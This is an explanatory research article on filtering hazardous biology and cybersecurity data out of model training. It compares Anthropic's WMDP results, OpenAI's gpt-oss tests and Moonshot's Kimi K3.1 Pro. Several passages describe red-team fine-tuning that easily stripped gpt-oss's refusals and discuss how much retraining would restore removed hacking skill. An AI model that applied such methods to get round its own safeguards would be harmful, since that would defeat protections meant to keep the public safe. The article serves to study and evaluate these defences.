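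Anthropic pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. It drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. The main result comes from a model Anthropic describes only as medium-sized. Its accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Random guessing would give 25%.

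Chen and colleagues call this a 33% relative reduction, because they count only the accuracy above guessing:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

The filtered model's lead over chance was about a third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Given the error margins of 0.4 points, the reduction could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%.

It's easy to read more into "33%" than the experiment supports. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

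$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this simple estimate, the unfiltered model had learned 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model 7.7%. Filtering therefore reduced the share by 3.9 percentage points, or about a third.

The result shows that a filter can reduce this kind of knowledge without obvious damage to other capabilities. At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics, though the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

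Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect a model that knew the subject well. The same formula gives reductions of 42% and 50% for the two filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* on the 868 multiple-choice questions, so the two experiments' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Chen and colleagues did not use the cloze test, on which most or all of the remaining lead disappeared in *Deep Ignorance*. They also chose the filter and its threshold using scores on WMDP, which could make the final figure look slightly better than it should. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so the relearning budget of their filtered model is unknown.

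### Halving the biology in gpt-oss

OpenAI's evidence is less encouraging, and O'Brien has described it as negative. It concerns gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The corpus still focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge.

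In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data to about half their size. They compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performs about as well on general benchmarks but was trained without that cut. They trained both models to stop refusing, using the same data, and expected o4-mini to do better at biology. It didn't, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

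This is a weaker test of filtering than Anthropic's or O'Brien and colleagues', because the two models were separate products and may have differed in many ways besides their biology data. The comparison also concerns the halving, and it can't show what the CBRN filter achieved because Wallace and colleagues don't say that o4-mini lacked that filter.

Halving the training data on a subject should have little effect. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each halving reduces it by the same small amount. A fact that appears 1,000 times would need about ten halvings to appear only once. OpenAI's result is good evidence against thinning out a subject, but it provides little evidence about removing the subject entirely.

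Wallace and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that if doubling the biology text made no visible difference, an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more of it. They did not test this directly, but they did fine-tune gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, simulating an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The training easily removed the model's refusals and improved its scores on many biology tests. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology evaluations, and worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

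This attack was more realistic than most in filtering research, because the attacker could use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. But the fine-tuned model could also search the web, so its scores don't measure how much biology knowledge was in its weights. The experiment also gives no relearning budget, because there was no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to attack in the same way.

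### Removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI filtered a different subject, cybersecurity, from the training data of a much larger model. The *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models have. The company announced the model in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face.

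*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced the skill to security material in the general midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security material and tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test in which the model has three attempts at each task to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores for the previous model, Kimi K3, and for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The last column is inferred from the percentages.

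| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% | 19 |

All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, or out of a multiple of 21. If there were 21 tasks, the filtered version completed two fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the two versions' results were independent, the test would need roughly 100 tasks for a 9.5-point gap to reach twice its standard error.

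Even taken at face value, the effect is modest. The unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. By Anthropic's measure, the relative reduction is about 10%, with a chance score of zero because nobody writes a working exploit by guessing. However, filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks for the unfiltered version to 19% for the released one. The unfiltered model solved nearly every task, which left little room to measure its advantage, and harder tasks might have shown a wider gap.

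Moonshot judged the result by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wants to avoid releasing open weights that extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. Moonshot ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had already been public for at least three months. On its own test, filtering also moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, though with 21 tasks the final difference would be a single task. An attacker, however, has more reason to care about the 81% than about how the model ranks against others.

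The filtering also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the filtering could not remove anything K3 had already learned in pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that masking medical text was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through pretraining, and Moonshot began even later. K3.1 Pro therefore tests withholding further training data from an already trained model, a much weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

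By early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability or an attempt to restore the removed skill by fine-tuning. The nearest independent evidence is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of the earlier model by British and American government institutes. K3 scored 32% on a public test of exploit development, ahead of the best earlier open model's 24% but well behind the leading closed models. It reached the most serious level of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These scores can't serve as a baseline for Moonshot's figures because the tests used different software and scoring.

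### Facts and skills

Moonshot's effect was small, possibly because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program behaves, try something and correct its mistakes. It would practise all of these skills while fixing ordinary bugs. General biology helps a model much less in predicting the outcome of a particular virology experiment.

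A rough formula makes the hypothesis more precise. Let $D_{\text{target}}$ be the amount of text about the target domain, $D_{\text{other}}$ the amount of related text, and $\tau$ the value of one related token for learning the target, compared with one target token. The model then learns the target as if it had read

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{target}} + \tau D_{\text{other}}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, a corpus contains 5 billion tokens about security and 1 trillion tokens of ordinary code, and $\tau$ is 0.01. The effective amount of training data is 15 billion tokens, and a perfect filter removes only a third of it, leaving 10 billion. In a second example, the corpus contains 5 billion tokens of specialised virology and 100 billion of other biology, and $\tau$ is 0.0001. Here a perfect filter removes almost all of the effective training data, lowering it from 5.01 billion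 tokens to 0.01 billion.

Feedback may widen the difference, because a model that tries an exploit can immediately see whether it worked and learn from the attempt, even without a text on the subject. It can't check a guess about a virus in the same way without a laboratory. In Moonshot's test, the model also receives the software's source code and a hint, so the prompt supplies many of the facts it needs, as the abstracts did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

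K3.1 Pro offers some support for the hypothesis. Its score rose from 33.3% to 81.0% after extra training on data from which Moonshot had removed the security material, so most of the gain seems to have come from general training. But the filter may have missed relevant data, and the extra training may have brought out knowledge that K3 already had. Marosi and Antal also offer some support for the hypothesis, having found that models can largely acquire a withheld programming language from everything else they learn.

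K3 itself suggests that exploit skill doesn't come automatically with good coding, since it was strong at programming but weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason, based on an American official's disputed allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would have covered programming well and hacking badly. If so, K3's training data was in effect filtered by accident, and the filtering worked quite well until Moonshot trained the model further.

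The idea that filtering works better on facts than on skills is still a hypothesis. Comparing Anthropic's 33% with Moonshot's 10% can't settle it, because the experiments differed in other ways. Anthropic filtered a medium-sized model's data from the start of pretraining and asked multiple-choice questions, while Moonshot filtered the later training of a huge model and set it practical tasks. Roland and colleagues filtered both cybersecurity and nuclear physics from the same models, but they measured only how well the models predicted text, and a model could be bad at predicting articles about hacking and still be able to hack.

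Another developer, the American company Thinking Machines Lab, wants to find out whether curating pretraining data can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats this as an open question, because a capable model might work out what the filter removed and because dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too hard to separate. For Inkling, the two open-weight models it released in 2026, the company relied on safety tests, outside testers and a fine-tuning study like OpenAI's, and concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

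Moonshot is best placed to measure how much training it would take to undo its filtering, because it has both the filtered and unfiltered versions of K3.1 Pro. It could fine-tune the released version on the removed security data and count the tokens and practice tasks needed to reach 90.5%. Outside researchers who can afford to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can also fine-tune the released weights, but they have no unfiltered version to compare it with.
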